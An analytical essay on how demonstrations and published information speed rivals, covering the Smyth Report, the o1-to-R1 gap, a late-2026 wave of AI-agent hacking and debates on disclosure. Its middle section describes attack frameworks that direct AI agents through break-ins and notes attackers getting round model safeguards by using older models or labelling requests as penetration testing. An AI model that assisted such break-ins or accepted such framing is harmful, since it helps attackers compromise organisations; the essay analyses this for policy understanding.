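On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, a book-length account of how it had developed the atomic bomb. The physicist Henry Smyth wrote it mainly for scientists and engineers who could explain the subject to their fellow citizens. Officials also wanted the book to settle what people who had worked on the project could say in public. In the preface, Smyth explains that secrecy had forced him to leave out many interesting developments.

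Szilard objected that the report still gave away too much because it "clearly indicates the road along which any other nations will have to travel". Officials decided that it revealed nothing vital. Groves wanted to protect the technical details and thought that other countries would soon learn the general outline anyway.

The historian Michael Gordin, whom Boyd quotes, calls the report "crucial" to the Soviet project and "perhaps the most important single source of American information". Soviet research institutes received thirty thousand translated copies. Gordin argues that without the report, the Soviets would have had to write a similar guide themselves.

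Gordin could be right even if the officials kept every technical detail secret. A country starting a bomb programme had to choose among several expensive ways of producing the material, and the report described which ones had worked for the Americans. That information could save the country years of work on dead ends.

Soviet readers studied the report closely enough to also learn from what the censors removed. The first edition contained a sentence about an unexpected problem in the American reactors, which was cut from the second. The Russian translation mostly followed the second edition but included the missing sentence. The translators had evidently compared the two editions, and the deletion may have shown them that the sentence was important.

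### Smyth or the spies?

The Soviet project also had agents inside the American one, notably the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall. The three main sources of American information reached different people:

| Source | What it supplied | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima | Proof that a bomb works | Everyone |
| The Smyth Report | The scale and general direction of a successful programme | Scientists and engineers across the Soviet Union |
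| Spies | Technical details, including a description of the bomb | Beria and Kurchatov, who strictly controlled what others saw |

Only Beria and Kurchatov saw all the intelligence, so the Smyth Report could help many people who never saw the spies' reports. The spies supplied details that Smyth had left out, but Soviet scientists couldn't be sure that these were reliable and had to check everything themselves. Even a detailed description of the bomb therefore left them with a lot of work.

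In the discussion by Schweber and colleagues, the historian Barton Bernstein thought it was unclear how much the Smyth Report sped up the Soviet bomb, because much of the project's history was still secret. The crash programme could draw on all three sources and on capable Soviet physicists. Nobody can rerun the project without one of them, so any figure for the years it saved would be a guess.

The hydrogen bomb is a better case for separating the effect of knowing that a weapon is possible from the effect of knowing how to build it, because the early American design that Fuchs passed on could not work. Holloway reports in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that intelligence about American work first got Soviet scientists interested in such a weapon. The Americans later abandoned the design Fuchs had described, and Soviet physicists came up with a different one, which they tested in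 August 1953.

The United States tested a large hydrogen device in November 1952. The test made Soviet weapon designers' work more urgent but taught them nothing useful about how to build one. Some of them kept trying to make an old American design work until early 1954, because they knew that a powerful hydrogen bomb was possible but not that the Americans had built theirs differently. A demonstration gives people a reason to keep going, but it can also encourage them to continue with a design that will never work.

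### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed American nuclear weapons, began the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a country without spies could design a nuclear bomb from published information. It gave the task to a few physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and had no access to weapons secrets. To test an idea, they could describe an experiment in writing, and the laboratory's experts would tell them what the result would be. By 1967 the physicists had a design on paper that the experts thought would probably work.

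The young physicists knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they could read nearly two decades of publications that the Soviet scientists of 1945 didn't have. The laboratory didn't test a group that lacked one of these advantages, so the experiment can't show how much each one helped. It does suggest that by the 1960s a few good physicists could design a bomb without secret information.

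Nobody asked them to produce the nuclear material or build the weapon, work that had required an entire industry in the Soviet Union. American planners' first proposals for international control, in 1946, had already concentrated on controlling uranium because the planners didn't expect scientific secrets to last.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a language model trained to reason at length before it answers. Researchers already knew that models do better when they write out their working. OpenAI had gone further by using reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts, to improve the reasoning itself. It published graphs showing that o1 scored higher with more computing power, both during training and while answering. But it kept the details of the training secret and hid most of the model's reasoning from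 users.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its model R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days later. R1 scored about as well as o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek published a paper describing how it had trained the model, and released the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone with suitable computers could run R1.

OpenAI's announcement of o1 showed DeepSeek and other competitors that this kind of training worked and that spending more on it would probably pay off. It also named the general technique, so it revealed slightly more than the fact that the training could work. DeepSeek already had much of the skill it needed. In February 2024 it had published a mathematics model trained with the same reinforcement learning algorithm that it later used for R1, and it previewed R1 only ten weeks after OpenAI announced o1. DeepSeek may therefore have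 begun some of the work before the announcement, and it might have reached a similar result without it, though perhaps later.

DeepSeek's paper also describes two approaches that failed. One used a second model to grade each step of the reasoning, and the other searched through many possible continuations, as some game-playing programs do. OpenAI's demonstration had not ruled out either approach. Other developers could learn from DeepSeek's paper that both had failed, and could also learn a method that worked.

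DeepSeek may also have copied some of OpenAI's output. Training a model on another model's answers is called distillation, and in January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this. DeepSeek later denied deliberately using OpenAI's output to train R1, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train its underlying model contained text written by OpenAI's models. The new part of o1 was its reasoning, and OpenAI hid most of it, so DeepSeek could not easily have copied it directly, although answers from older models might still have helped.

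The public evidence isn't enough to tell how much knowing it could be done, published research, copied output and DeepSeek's own work each contributed. Knowing it could be done was probably most useful for deciding where to spend money and computing power, but it can't explain how DeepSeek knew what to do next.

### How far behind are open-weight models now?

The 130 days between o1 and R1 turned out to be a fairly typical delay. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compares models whose weights anyone can download with proprietary ones, using a common index of test scores. For each open-weight model, Raschka counts the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score:

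| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out in November, and it grows by one day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

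Other measurements give somewhat different answers. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. Willison reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that when Moonshot announced the model in October, it scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on a different index, and only Claude Opus 5.5 did better.

The choice of tests can also make the lag look shorter than it is. *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests whose questions were private. Developers can prepare their models for a public test, and its questions may end up in the training data, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work.

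These figures combine the effect of knowing that something can be done with the effects of published research, distillation, better chips and the developers' own discoveries. Raschka points out that a laboratory may have reached a score privately before releasing the model, so the full technical gap may be longer. The release date is still the better starting point for studying the effect of this knowledge, because competitors usually can't react to a success before they learn of it. The figures show that the developers of the best open-weight models can now match a publicly demonstrated level of performance within months.

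### Why skill matters so much

Suppose a second laboratory faces the same $100 million cost and $500 million prize as the first, but its scientists would succeed only one time in ten even if the device is possible. Before the demonstration, their chance of success is 1/9 × 1/10, or about 1%. Afterwards it is 10%, the same as the skilled laboratory's chance at the beginning, and the expected loss is still $50 million.

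The weaker laboratory needs a method that improves its odds or a tool that lowers the cost of trying. With a 10% chance of success, the project would be worthwhile only if it cost less than $50 million. A demonstration might still persuade the laboratory to try if its managers overestimate their skill, as al-Qaeda seems to have done.

Every government has known since August 1945 that an atomic bomb works, yet only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Many others never wanted them or agreed by treaty not to build them, so this number does not show how many could have succeeded. Iraq, which did try, is a more useful example. According to Boyd, Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi weapons scientist who defected in 1994, recalled that American reports on the wartime project had been valuable to the Iraqi programme. Iraq had money, scientists and a published account of the American project, but it had no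 bomb when the Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed ended its efforts.

In September 2024, OpenAI showed that the approach behind reasoning models worked, and skilled developers could start using that knowledge. People who couldn't train such a model gained little until January 2025, when they could download a finished one. This group included small companies, students and ordinary criminals. By late 2026, attackers were using open-weight models to break into computers.

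## Why did AI-driven hacking spread so fast in late 2026?

In October 2026, one group of hackers targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days using ARTEX, a free program that directs AI agents through a break-in. ARTEX had been public for about three months, but attackers could have done something similar before its release, and a few had.

### What AI agents could do in 2025

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program that runs the commands the model writes. The program returns each result to the model, which uses it to write the next command. This suits hacking because much of a break-in consists of trying things and reacting to the results.

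By mid-2025 AI agents were already good at parts of hacking. In June an agent built by the company XBOW led the American rankings on HackerOne, a website where companies pay people to find flaws in their software. In August Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November it reported that hackers it believed worked for the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. The agent had done 80 to 90% of the work, though it had made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work.

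The Chinese group had built its own framework, software that divides an attack into tasks, gives them to agents and tracks what they find. But free frameworks existed too. iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks* describes one, HexStrike AI, which connected security tools to models such as Claude and GPT. Its developer had published the code, and a researcher found people discussing it on criminal forums.

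Most criminals were slow to follow. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) reports that in early 2026 a few attackers were giving their agents detailed written plans, while people on criminal forums mostly just typed requests to a chatbot. Some were installing uncensored models from 2023. This was probably an adoption overhang, since the methods already worked but few criminals used them.

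In 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast that by 2027 AI tools would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known flaws, and that attacks on systems without the latest security fixes would increase.

### From June to December 2026

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," it said. That summer, AI models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got into real computer systems while undergoing security tests. They mostly used basic methods, such as reusing exposed passwords (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

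ARTEX appeared on GitHub, a code-sharing website, in July. Its author, who writes in Chinese under the name Autumn-27, presented it as a tool for penetration testing, in which organisations have their own systems attacked to find weak points. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) explains that the user names a target and a goal, and a planning agent splits the goal into tasks. Other agents carry out the tasks and add what they learn to a shared record. The user can connect almost any language model and has little to do after that. Within weeks, criminals and spies were using ARTEX against real targets.

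Attackers used other frameworks as well. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warned in August that the first waves of agent-driven attacks had begun (Kapko, 2026, *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*). It later traced a series of operations in August and September to Chinese-speaking attackers using Cairn, another free framework.

On 8 October ARTEX's author publicly denied any connection with the attacks, took the code off GitHub and announced that future versions would be closed. But other people kept offering copies for anyone to download. Cox (2026) interviewed several of them in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*.

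On 13 November the FBI warned that both criminals and states were using the ARTEX framework against governments and dozens of important industries. Some attackers had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI found that ARTEX let people with "minimal technical expertise" attack many targets at once, and expected it to stay available through copies, adapted versions and a commercial edition (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*).

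The NCSC reported a rise in such attacks on 24 November, and Italian and Swiss agencies issued warnings around the same time. On 30 November the Chinese company ThreatBook withdrew the free version of CyberStrikeAI, a third framework, which it had bought two months earlier. By then GitHub users had copied the project more than 1,300 times, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026), and some copies remained online.

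### How many attacks were there?

Nobody has a complete count. The published figures cover different groups, tools and periods:

| Measure | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Operations by Chinese-speaking attackers using Cairn | August and September | 25, against at least 19 organisations |
| Organisations hacked by at least three groups using Cairn | Reported on 20 October | Over 100 |
| Organisations targeted by one group using ARTEX | 11 days in October | Over 200 |
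| ARTEX control panels visible on the internet | Reported by mid-November | Over 1,600 |
| Reports of unauthorised access to Japan's privacy regulator | 1 to 16 October | 830 |

The first row comes from Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026). *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the attackers got access or data at 10 of the organisations, so they succeeded against at most about half of the known targets. The figure of over 100 comes from *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026).

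The security company CrowdStrike tracked a group that targeted over 200 organisations, or about 18 new ones a day (Sabin, 2026, *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools*). That pace would keep a large team of people busy. But the count includes failed attacks, so it is better evidence of how easily the group could launch attacks than of how much it stole.

The number of control panels is a rough guide to how widely ARTEX spread. Censys, the company that counted them, pointed out that many more may be hidden behind firewalls. Some of the visible ones may also belong to penetration testers or to researchers studying the tool.

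The Japanese figure is the most striking, and it doesn't depend on anyone detecting the use of AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the regulator received fewer than 200 breach reports a month in the spring but about 52 a day in early October, roughly eight times the spring rate. Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI, but nobody has shown how many. A single attack on a shared supplier can also lead dozens of its customers to file reports, so the number of separate attacks may have risen less.

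### What did the NCSC see, and when?

On 22 September Martin reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, when the NCSC published its annual review, Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that officials were worried by the number of flaws coming to light, but that experts still had not seen "a corresponding rise in exploitation".

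Three weeks later the agency announced a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. If the rise began in September, it is puzzling that experts had not seen it by early November.

The period under review may be part of the answer. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) is the AI chapter of an annual review covering the year that ended on 31 August, before the rise began. Victims also need time to notice and report a break-in, and investigators need more time to work out that an AI agent was responsible.

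The two statements are also about different things, the first about the exploitation of software flaws in general and the second about attacks that used AI. Suppose that in early September a country has 1,000 attacks a week, of which 10 involve AI agents, and that the AI attacks double every three weeks while the rest stay level. After nine weeks there are 80 AI attacks a week, but the total has risen by only 7%, which analysts could easily miss. After twelve weeks, AI attacks have grown sixteenfold to 160 a week, and the total has risen by 15%. These invented numbers show how both statements could be accurate.

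The NCSC's post of 24 November, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), says that none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting was new, and that the tools the agents ran "provide no new capability" to a typical attacker. But according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, the same post credits the frameworks with "an uplift in capability".

These two remarks are compatible because the first is about individual tools and the second about how agents use them. An agent may run the same scanner as a human attacker, but it works faster, checks everything, reacts to failures at once and costs little. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) examines campaigns of this kind and reports that the agents used standard tools. In one of these campaigns, the agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes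 of activity over two days (Faisal, 2026, *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed*). A skilled person could have typed any of the commands, but not at the agent's rate of one every ten or eleven seconds.

### Does it count as an overhang?

The first section set out reach, motive and pace as the three conditions for the release of an overhang. Motive is the easiest to establish. Criminals wanted money and data long before 2026, and states wanted secrets.

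AI-driven hacking was within reach of competent groups well before they took it up. The vulnerable computers were already online, capable models were for sale, and in 2025 a group could have built its own framework, as the Chinese hackers did, or adapted HexStrike AI. Amateurs who could not plan a break-in, or tell when an agent had gone wrong, could do much less until a framework did most of that work for them. For them, ARTEX was closer to a new capability, like the leak of EternalBlue in 2017.

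Attackers' use of AI clearly rose fast, but it is harder to judge whether it rose faster than the models improved. AI models were also improving quickly in 2026, and nobody has published a measure of how much better the attackers' models became between, say, June and October. The NCSC's remark about ordinary tools and old weaknesses suggests that the attacks did not depend on a breakthrough.

The wave of attacks therefore looks like a partial overhang, larger for skilled groups than for beginners. The evidence doesn't show how many attacks came from each.

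### A free tool that packaged the skill

The most obvious explanation for the wave is that free, easy-to-use frameworks became available. ARTEX came out in July, attackers were using it within weeks, and the NCSC dates the rise to September. Cisco Talos says ARTEX's open release and the copies that followed "almost certainly" helped different kinds of attacker adopt it. Italy's cyber agency says AI agents in general now let even attackers "with little structure" get results that used to depend on skilled people and large resources.

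An attacker may need to contribute very little. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes Eric Loui of CrowdStrike on an attack against a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked an AI agent for a way in, without saying which services to examine or how to study them. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw.

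Attacks were also cheap. YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026) reports that ARTEX took over an outdated server in 35 minutes for €2 in a laboratory test by the Dutch cyber agency. At that price, 1,000 attempts would cost €2,000, so a criminal could profit even if only one succeeded, provided it brought in more than €2,000. Real targets are often better defended than the test server, and each attempt still carries some risk of arrest. But frameworks cut the cost of trying for almost all of the 1,000 actors in the third section's calculation.

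But ARTEX can't be the whole explanation. HexStrike AI was also free and appealed to criminals, but it did not set off a wave of this size in 2025. The attackers who used Cairn in August and September achieved similar results without ARTEX. When several tools become popular in the same few months, they may share a cause. The NCSC named five frameworks besides ARTEX and said that "different tools come and go".

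### Better models

The shared cause could be improvements in AI models, especially open-weight ones, which attackers can run without the developer monitoring them. Sam Rubin of Unit 42 told Sabin that these models "are getting close to frontier-level capabilities" and that attackers who combine them with ARTEX or Cairn do serious harm to organisations.

Attackers' choice of models suggests that they did not need the best ones. The FBI examined ARTEX installations that attackers controlled and found that DeepSeek's Flash models were by far the most common. These models were cheap and reasonably capable, and did not visibly refuse requests that the user described as penetration testing. Loui also said that many attackers were using older models whose safeguards were easy to get round. The strongest open-weight model of late 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, can't have started the rise, because Moonshot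 released its weights only in November.

But a cheap model in 2026 could still be much better than a cheap model in 2025, and a moderate improvement can matter a lot when a task has many steps. Suppose a break-in takes ten steps, and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will complete the whole attack only 0.8^10, or about 11%, of the time. A better model that gets each step right 95% of the time will succeed in about 60% of its attacks. An attacker who had tried the first model might have dismissed AI hacking as a gimmick, then changed their mind after trying the second.

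A framework can produce the same improvement without a better model. If it detects failures and has the first model retry each failed step once, and the two tries are independent, each step succeeds 96% of the time and the whole attack 66% of the time. In practice the tries aren't fully independent, since a model that misunderstands a problem may fail at it twice. Still, better models and better frameworks partly substitute for each other, so we can't tell from an attack's success alone which of them was responsible.

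Researchers could test whether attackers in 2025 mainly lacked a good framework or a good enough model by running HexStrike AI and ARTEX against the same test network, each with a cheap model from 2025 and a cheap model from 2026. If ARTEX did well even with the older model, the attackers had mainly lacked a good framework. If both frameworks failed with the older model and worked with the newer one, the attackers had lacked a good enough model, and the overhang was smaller than it seems.

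### Stolen access, publicity and labelling

Running agents all day costs money, but some attackers avoid paying. Amazon described groups that used ARTEX to steal companies' credentials for paid AI models, then used the stolen access to look for more. The NCSC also mentions illegal resellers of access to commercial models. An attacker who buys from one gets a strong model cheaply and is harder for the developer to identify and ban.

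Stolen access probably did more to enlarge the wave than to start it. If an attempt costs a few euros, computing costs will deter few first-time users, but they matter to a group that runs agents against hundreds of targets. The attackers who used DeepSeek's cheap models had little need to steal access.

Publicity explains the wave's later growth better than its beginning. The Five Eyes warning in June was general and offered attackers no method. Most news coverage of ARTEX came in October and November, after the first attacks. By then, people who had never heard of such a tool could read that it was free, easy to use and effective against banks and governments. Such coverage is an attention hazard, and the author's withdrawal in October may have added to it by making the tool more notorious.

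The Swiss cyber agency found that the number of AI agents accessible over the internet had "almost doubled" since October. ARTEX's author had withdrawn it by early October, so the original release can't directly explain this growth. Publicity, copying among attackers, other frameworks, or researchers setting up the tools out of curiosity could all explain it.

Some of the apparent rise may come from better detection. Agents leave distinctive traces in the scripts they write, such as section headings and notes on their reasoning. Once investigators know these signs, they can recognise AI in attacks they would once have attributed to humans. Reported AI attacks could then increase even if actual ones did not. Security companies also have a commercial reason to emphasise a frightening new threat.

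Relabelling can't easily explain everything, though. The Japanese figures include all unauthorised access, whether or not anyone suspected AI. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Sabin that companies that investigate break-ins were at capacity worldwide and that some were turning clients away. Relabelling old attacks would not create that much extra work. But some of that work may have had nothing to do with AI. In November, for example, an unknown group infected about 178 major websites in less than a day, apparently without AI.

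### What the timing supports

The dates fit some explanations better than others:

| Explanation | When it appeared | How well it fits a rise from September |
|---|---|---|
| Free frameworks | ARTEX in July, HexStrike AI in 2025 | Well for ARTEX, but the earlier framework had no such effect |
| Better open-weight models | Gradually through 2025 and 2026 | Well, but it doesn't explain the particular month |
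| Cheap or stolen access | Resellers and thefts reported during the wave | Better as a reason for the scale than for the start |
| Publicity | General in June, specific mostly from October | Poorly for the start, well for later growth |
| Better detection | As investigators learned the signs | Could exaggerate the rise, but not Japan's total |

Most likely, cheap models became good enough at hacking during 2025 and early 2026, and easy-to-use frameworks then let many more people use them. Publicity and stolen access helped the hacking spread. This account would explain why HexStrike AI had less effect than ARTEX, why several frameworks caught on at the same time, and why the rise came soon after July.

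Timing alone can't confirm it. The attacks may have been increasing before September without anyone recognising them, since Faisal dates the campaigns in Unit 42's study to between July and September. The causes also overlapped within a few months and probably reinforced one another. If many attackers needed both a good model and an easy framework, there is no correct way to divide their attacks between the two, for the reason given in the third section. No agency has published weekly counts of attackers that start before July and use the same method throughout. Such counts would help to show whether the number grew steadily by copying or jumped after a particular release.

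The attackers also had less to reorganise than the defenders, which helps to explain why they moved first. David Chismon of the NCSC argues that an attacker's agent gets a clear signal, because an exploit either works or doesn't. A defender's agent has no such signal, and it acts on systems that people are using. If it installs a patch that cuts off the staff's remote access, it causes the kind of disruption it was meant to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each step and answer for it, whereas an attacker whose agent breaks something can move on to the next target.

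### Noisy attacks and stronger models

Agent-driven attacks are easy to detect because agents try so many things so quickly. The NCSC also says that organisations could prevent "nearly everything" it has seen by following established practice, such as installing patches and not leaving passwords or keys exposed. As with EternalBlue, defenders held much of the unused capability.

Detection helps only if somebody reacts in time. When a break-in takes three hours, an alert that staff read the next morning is of little use, and an attacker who wants data may not care about triggering it. The NCSC adds that future frameworks may be harder to detect if their developers prioritize stealth.

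The attackers' models may also improve. On 1 December the NCSC reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test yet built by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI. The test network had no deliberately planted flaws, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and titled its post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

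These results came after the autumn attacks, so they can't explain those attacks. But if open-weight models reach the same level within months, as they recently have on other tests, attackers will be able to do things they couldn't do in 2026. A second wave could then result more from new capability than from an overhang, and patching old flaws would offer less protection.

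## When does publicity help weaker adversaries more than defenders?

When the FBI warned about ARTEX in November 2026, system administrators learned what to prepare for, but criminals who had never heard of the tool also learned that it was easy to get and that it worked. Most public warnings reach both attackers and defenders. Whether they do more good than harm depends mainly on how many new attackers they attract and whether defenders can repair the weakness before those attackers are ready.

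### Restraint or public pressure

Boyd, a national security analyst, argues that people who discover a weakness should often keep quiet about it. He wants scientists, journalists and other citizens to treat restraint as a civic duty, and to criticise people who ignore it. He doesn't want new laws against publication, because he thinks they would be unacceptable and wouldn't work.

Boyd doubts the claim, often made by people who publish a weakness, that any competent terrorist would have thought of it already. He cites the memo in which al-Zawahiri admitted that al-Qaeda had noticed biological weapons only because of its enemies' warnings. He also describes a 1975 report in Britain's *Sunday Times* that the patent office had allowed the formula for the nerve agent VX to be published. Several countries had declassified the formula years before, but an amateur would have struggled to find it.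 According to a researcher whom Boyd cites, the story prompted Iraq to start its nerve gas programme.

Boyd wants journalists to ask whether anyone can fix the weakness in time, and whether there is another way to alert the people responsible. In 2005 ABC News sent graduate students undercover to test security at research reactors on 25 university campuses. Six weeks before the broadcast, it told the universities and the government its findings, so they had time to tighten security.

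Some defences also work better when attackers know little about them. Thieves can't tell which cars carry a hidden Lojack transmitter, which lets police track a stolen vehicle, and a study that Boyd cites found that these transmitters reduced car theft overall. A visible steering-wheel lock, by contrast, just sends a thief to the next car. Boyd thinks it is a mistake to publish reports on gaps in the detection of smuggled nuclear material, because they direct smugglers to the least protected routes.

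The legal scholar Laura Donohue had made the opposing case in a 2005 newspaper article, *Censoring science won't make us any safer*. Two Stanford researchers, Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu, had analysed how botulinum toxin might spread through the American milk supply. A health official called their paper "a road map for terrorists" and asked a scientific journal not to publish it, and the journal delayed it. Donohue argued that citizens are entitled to know when their milk, water or hospitals lack protection. If nobody can discuss the danger, companies and governments face less pressure to pay for protection, and companies may lobby against requirements to install it.

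*Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel 2010) explains why owners may do too little without that pressure. The owner of a chemical plant expects to pay for repairs after an attack, but not for all the harm to the neighbours, and so has a financial reason to spend less on security than the neighbours would want. American power companies, for example, kept few spares for large transformers that can take months to replace. They began to take the problem seriously only after many published articles drew attention to it.

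Telling the authorities privately doesn't always solve this problem. American nuclear regulators knew from intelligence assessments that attackers might use certain weapons against power plants. They still left those weapons out of their security standard, because the industry considered them too expensive to defend against.

Boyd and Donohue agree more than their conclusions suggest. Boyd accepts that journalists must sometimes expose official incompetence, and Donohue accepts that secrecy made sense for the design of nuclear weapons, which had few other uses. They differ mainly on how often owners will act without public pressure. The studies of software flaws support both of them, because disclosure made companies release patches sooner but also led to more attacks.

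Boyd admits that terrorists have ignored most of the weaknesses publicised since 2001. In 2002, two snipers terrorised the Washington area by shooting people from a car, but eight years later nobody had carried out a similar attack. He argues that a single spectacular attack could change this pattern, so people should judge the danger in advance instead of relying on recent experience. That is reasonable for catastrophic weapons, but the same argument could justify silence about almost anything.

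### What secrecy costs the side that keeps it

In *The Weapon of Openness*, Kantrowitz (1989) argues that secrecy weakens the side that keeps it. The title comes from the physicist Niels Bohr, who thought openness should be a democracy's best weapon. Kantrowitz accepts that openness gives information to adversaries, but he thinks an open society gains more from it than its adversaries do in a long peacetime rivalry.

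His explanation is that research advances when people try new ideas and others find the mistakes. He calls some mistakes "cherished" because powerful people have staked money or their reputations on them. In open science, outsiders can attack a cherished mistake in a journal, but in a secret project they never see it, and insiders usually settle the matter by political strength. Officials also learn to use secrecy to hide waste and failure, and the habit spreads.

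Secrecy can keep mistakes from being found even when nobody is acting in bad faith. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence so that nobody could use it to make the toxin, but Lewis and colleagues point out that this also severely limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received samples of the bacteria, they found that an existing antitoxin worked after all.

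An attempt to enforce secrecy can also draw attention to the secret. In 1979 the American government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing a journalist's account of how a hydrogen bomb works. A government physicist whom Boyd quotes thought the article would have been "quickly forgotten" if officials had declined to comment. By trying to suppress it, they implied that the journalist had got something right.

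Kantrowitz gives few examples, and companies often develop successful products in secret without the decay he predicts. He also does not object to secrets such as the positions of submarines, and he accepts that a new organisation can use secrecy well for a short time, as American scientists did in the Second World War. His argument is therefore strongest against permanent secrecy about a whole field of research, and has little force against keeping one flaw quiet for a few months while somebody repairs it.

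### Shapiro and Siegel's model

Shapiro and Siegel model a contest between a government that wants to protect society and a terrorist group that wants to do as much damage as possible. They analyse two types of information. General information describes how a system works, and either side can study it to find unnoticed weaknesses. Target-specific information describes a weakness the government already knows about.

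For general information, the contest has four steps:

1. The government decides how much to publish.
2. Both sides search for weaknesses, and the published information speeds up both searches.
3. The government protects the weak points it finds.
4. The terrorists either search for another period or attack the best target they have found so far.

Each extra period of searching gives the terrorists about the same chance of finding a better target. But the cost of searching keeps rising, because they have to support people in the field while the government protects more of the possible targets. Eventually they stop searching and attack.

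Whether the government should publish depends on which side makes better use of the information. If the government finds and fixes weaknesses much faster, the terrorists may not bother to search and will rarely hit a valuable target. If the terrorists are much better at searching, the government should publish nothing. Between these extremes, publishing generally becomes more worthwhile as the government's advantage grows.

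Suppose, as a simplification, the government has a 5% chance of finding a weakness each month and the terrorists have a 1% chance. The terrorists will then find it first about one time in six. If publication raises these chances to 20% and 2%, they will find it first only about one time in eleven. If it raises them to 10% and 4%, they will find it first about two times in seven. Doubling both chances would leave the terrorists' chance of finding it first at about one in six, although one side or the other would find the weakness sooner on average.

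Fingerprint checks at the American border show how publicity can help defenders more than adversaries. Wein and Manas Baveja used published data on fingerprint readers to show that terrorists could exploit the way the system handled poor-quality prints. They also showed that taking more fingerprints from people with poor prints would improve the system, even if terrorists knew exactly how it worked, and the government began to adopt a version of this. The system's managers had never thought of the problem, so they would not have known which experts to consult in private.

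For target-specific information, the search is already over. The government decides what to publish about each weakness, and the terrorists then attack the known target that offers them the most. Publication makes it more likely that they know about a target, but it can also make an attack on it less likely to succeed. With invented numbers for a single target, the trade-off looks like this:

| Target | Chance that terrorists know of it | Chance that an attack succeeds | Both together |
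|---|---|---|---|
| Well known, government silent | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Well known, government publishes | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| Obscure, government silent | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Obscure, government publishes | 100% | 30% | 30% |

Publication makes the well-known target safer but puts the obscure one at much greater risk. With these numbers, the government should publish only if there is more than a 60% chance that the terrorists already know.

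Shapiro and Siegel find that publishing target-specific information is most likely to help when terrorists probably know of the weakness already, when publication greatly improves the defence, and when it would cause little political backlash. Anyone can see tank cars of dangerous chemicals passing near the US Capitol, so terrorists learn little from public discussion of them. But if the explosives tests at airports routinely missed one class of explosive, terrorists would need a lot of research to find out, so the government should keep the flaw secret.

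When there are several targets, protecting one better may send the terrorists to another that the government values more, so the government has to consider all of them together. If publication makes each dollar spent on defence more effective, a government with a larger budget gains more from it.

The model assumes that officials want what is best for society, but officials also want to avoid blame. Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 American homeland security officials, and 53% thought a political backlash very likely if they released information about a weakness that terrorists then attacked. Most said secrecy had increased since 2000, and 60% thought the changes in how the government controlled information had made no difference to safety or had harmed it. These opinions are weak evidence about safety itself, but they suggest that officials have personal reasons to keep too much secret.

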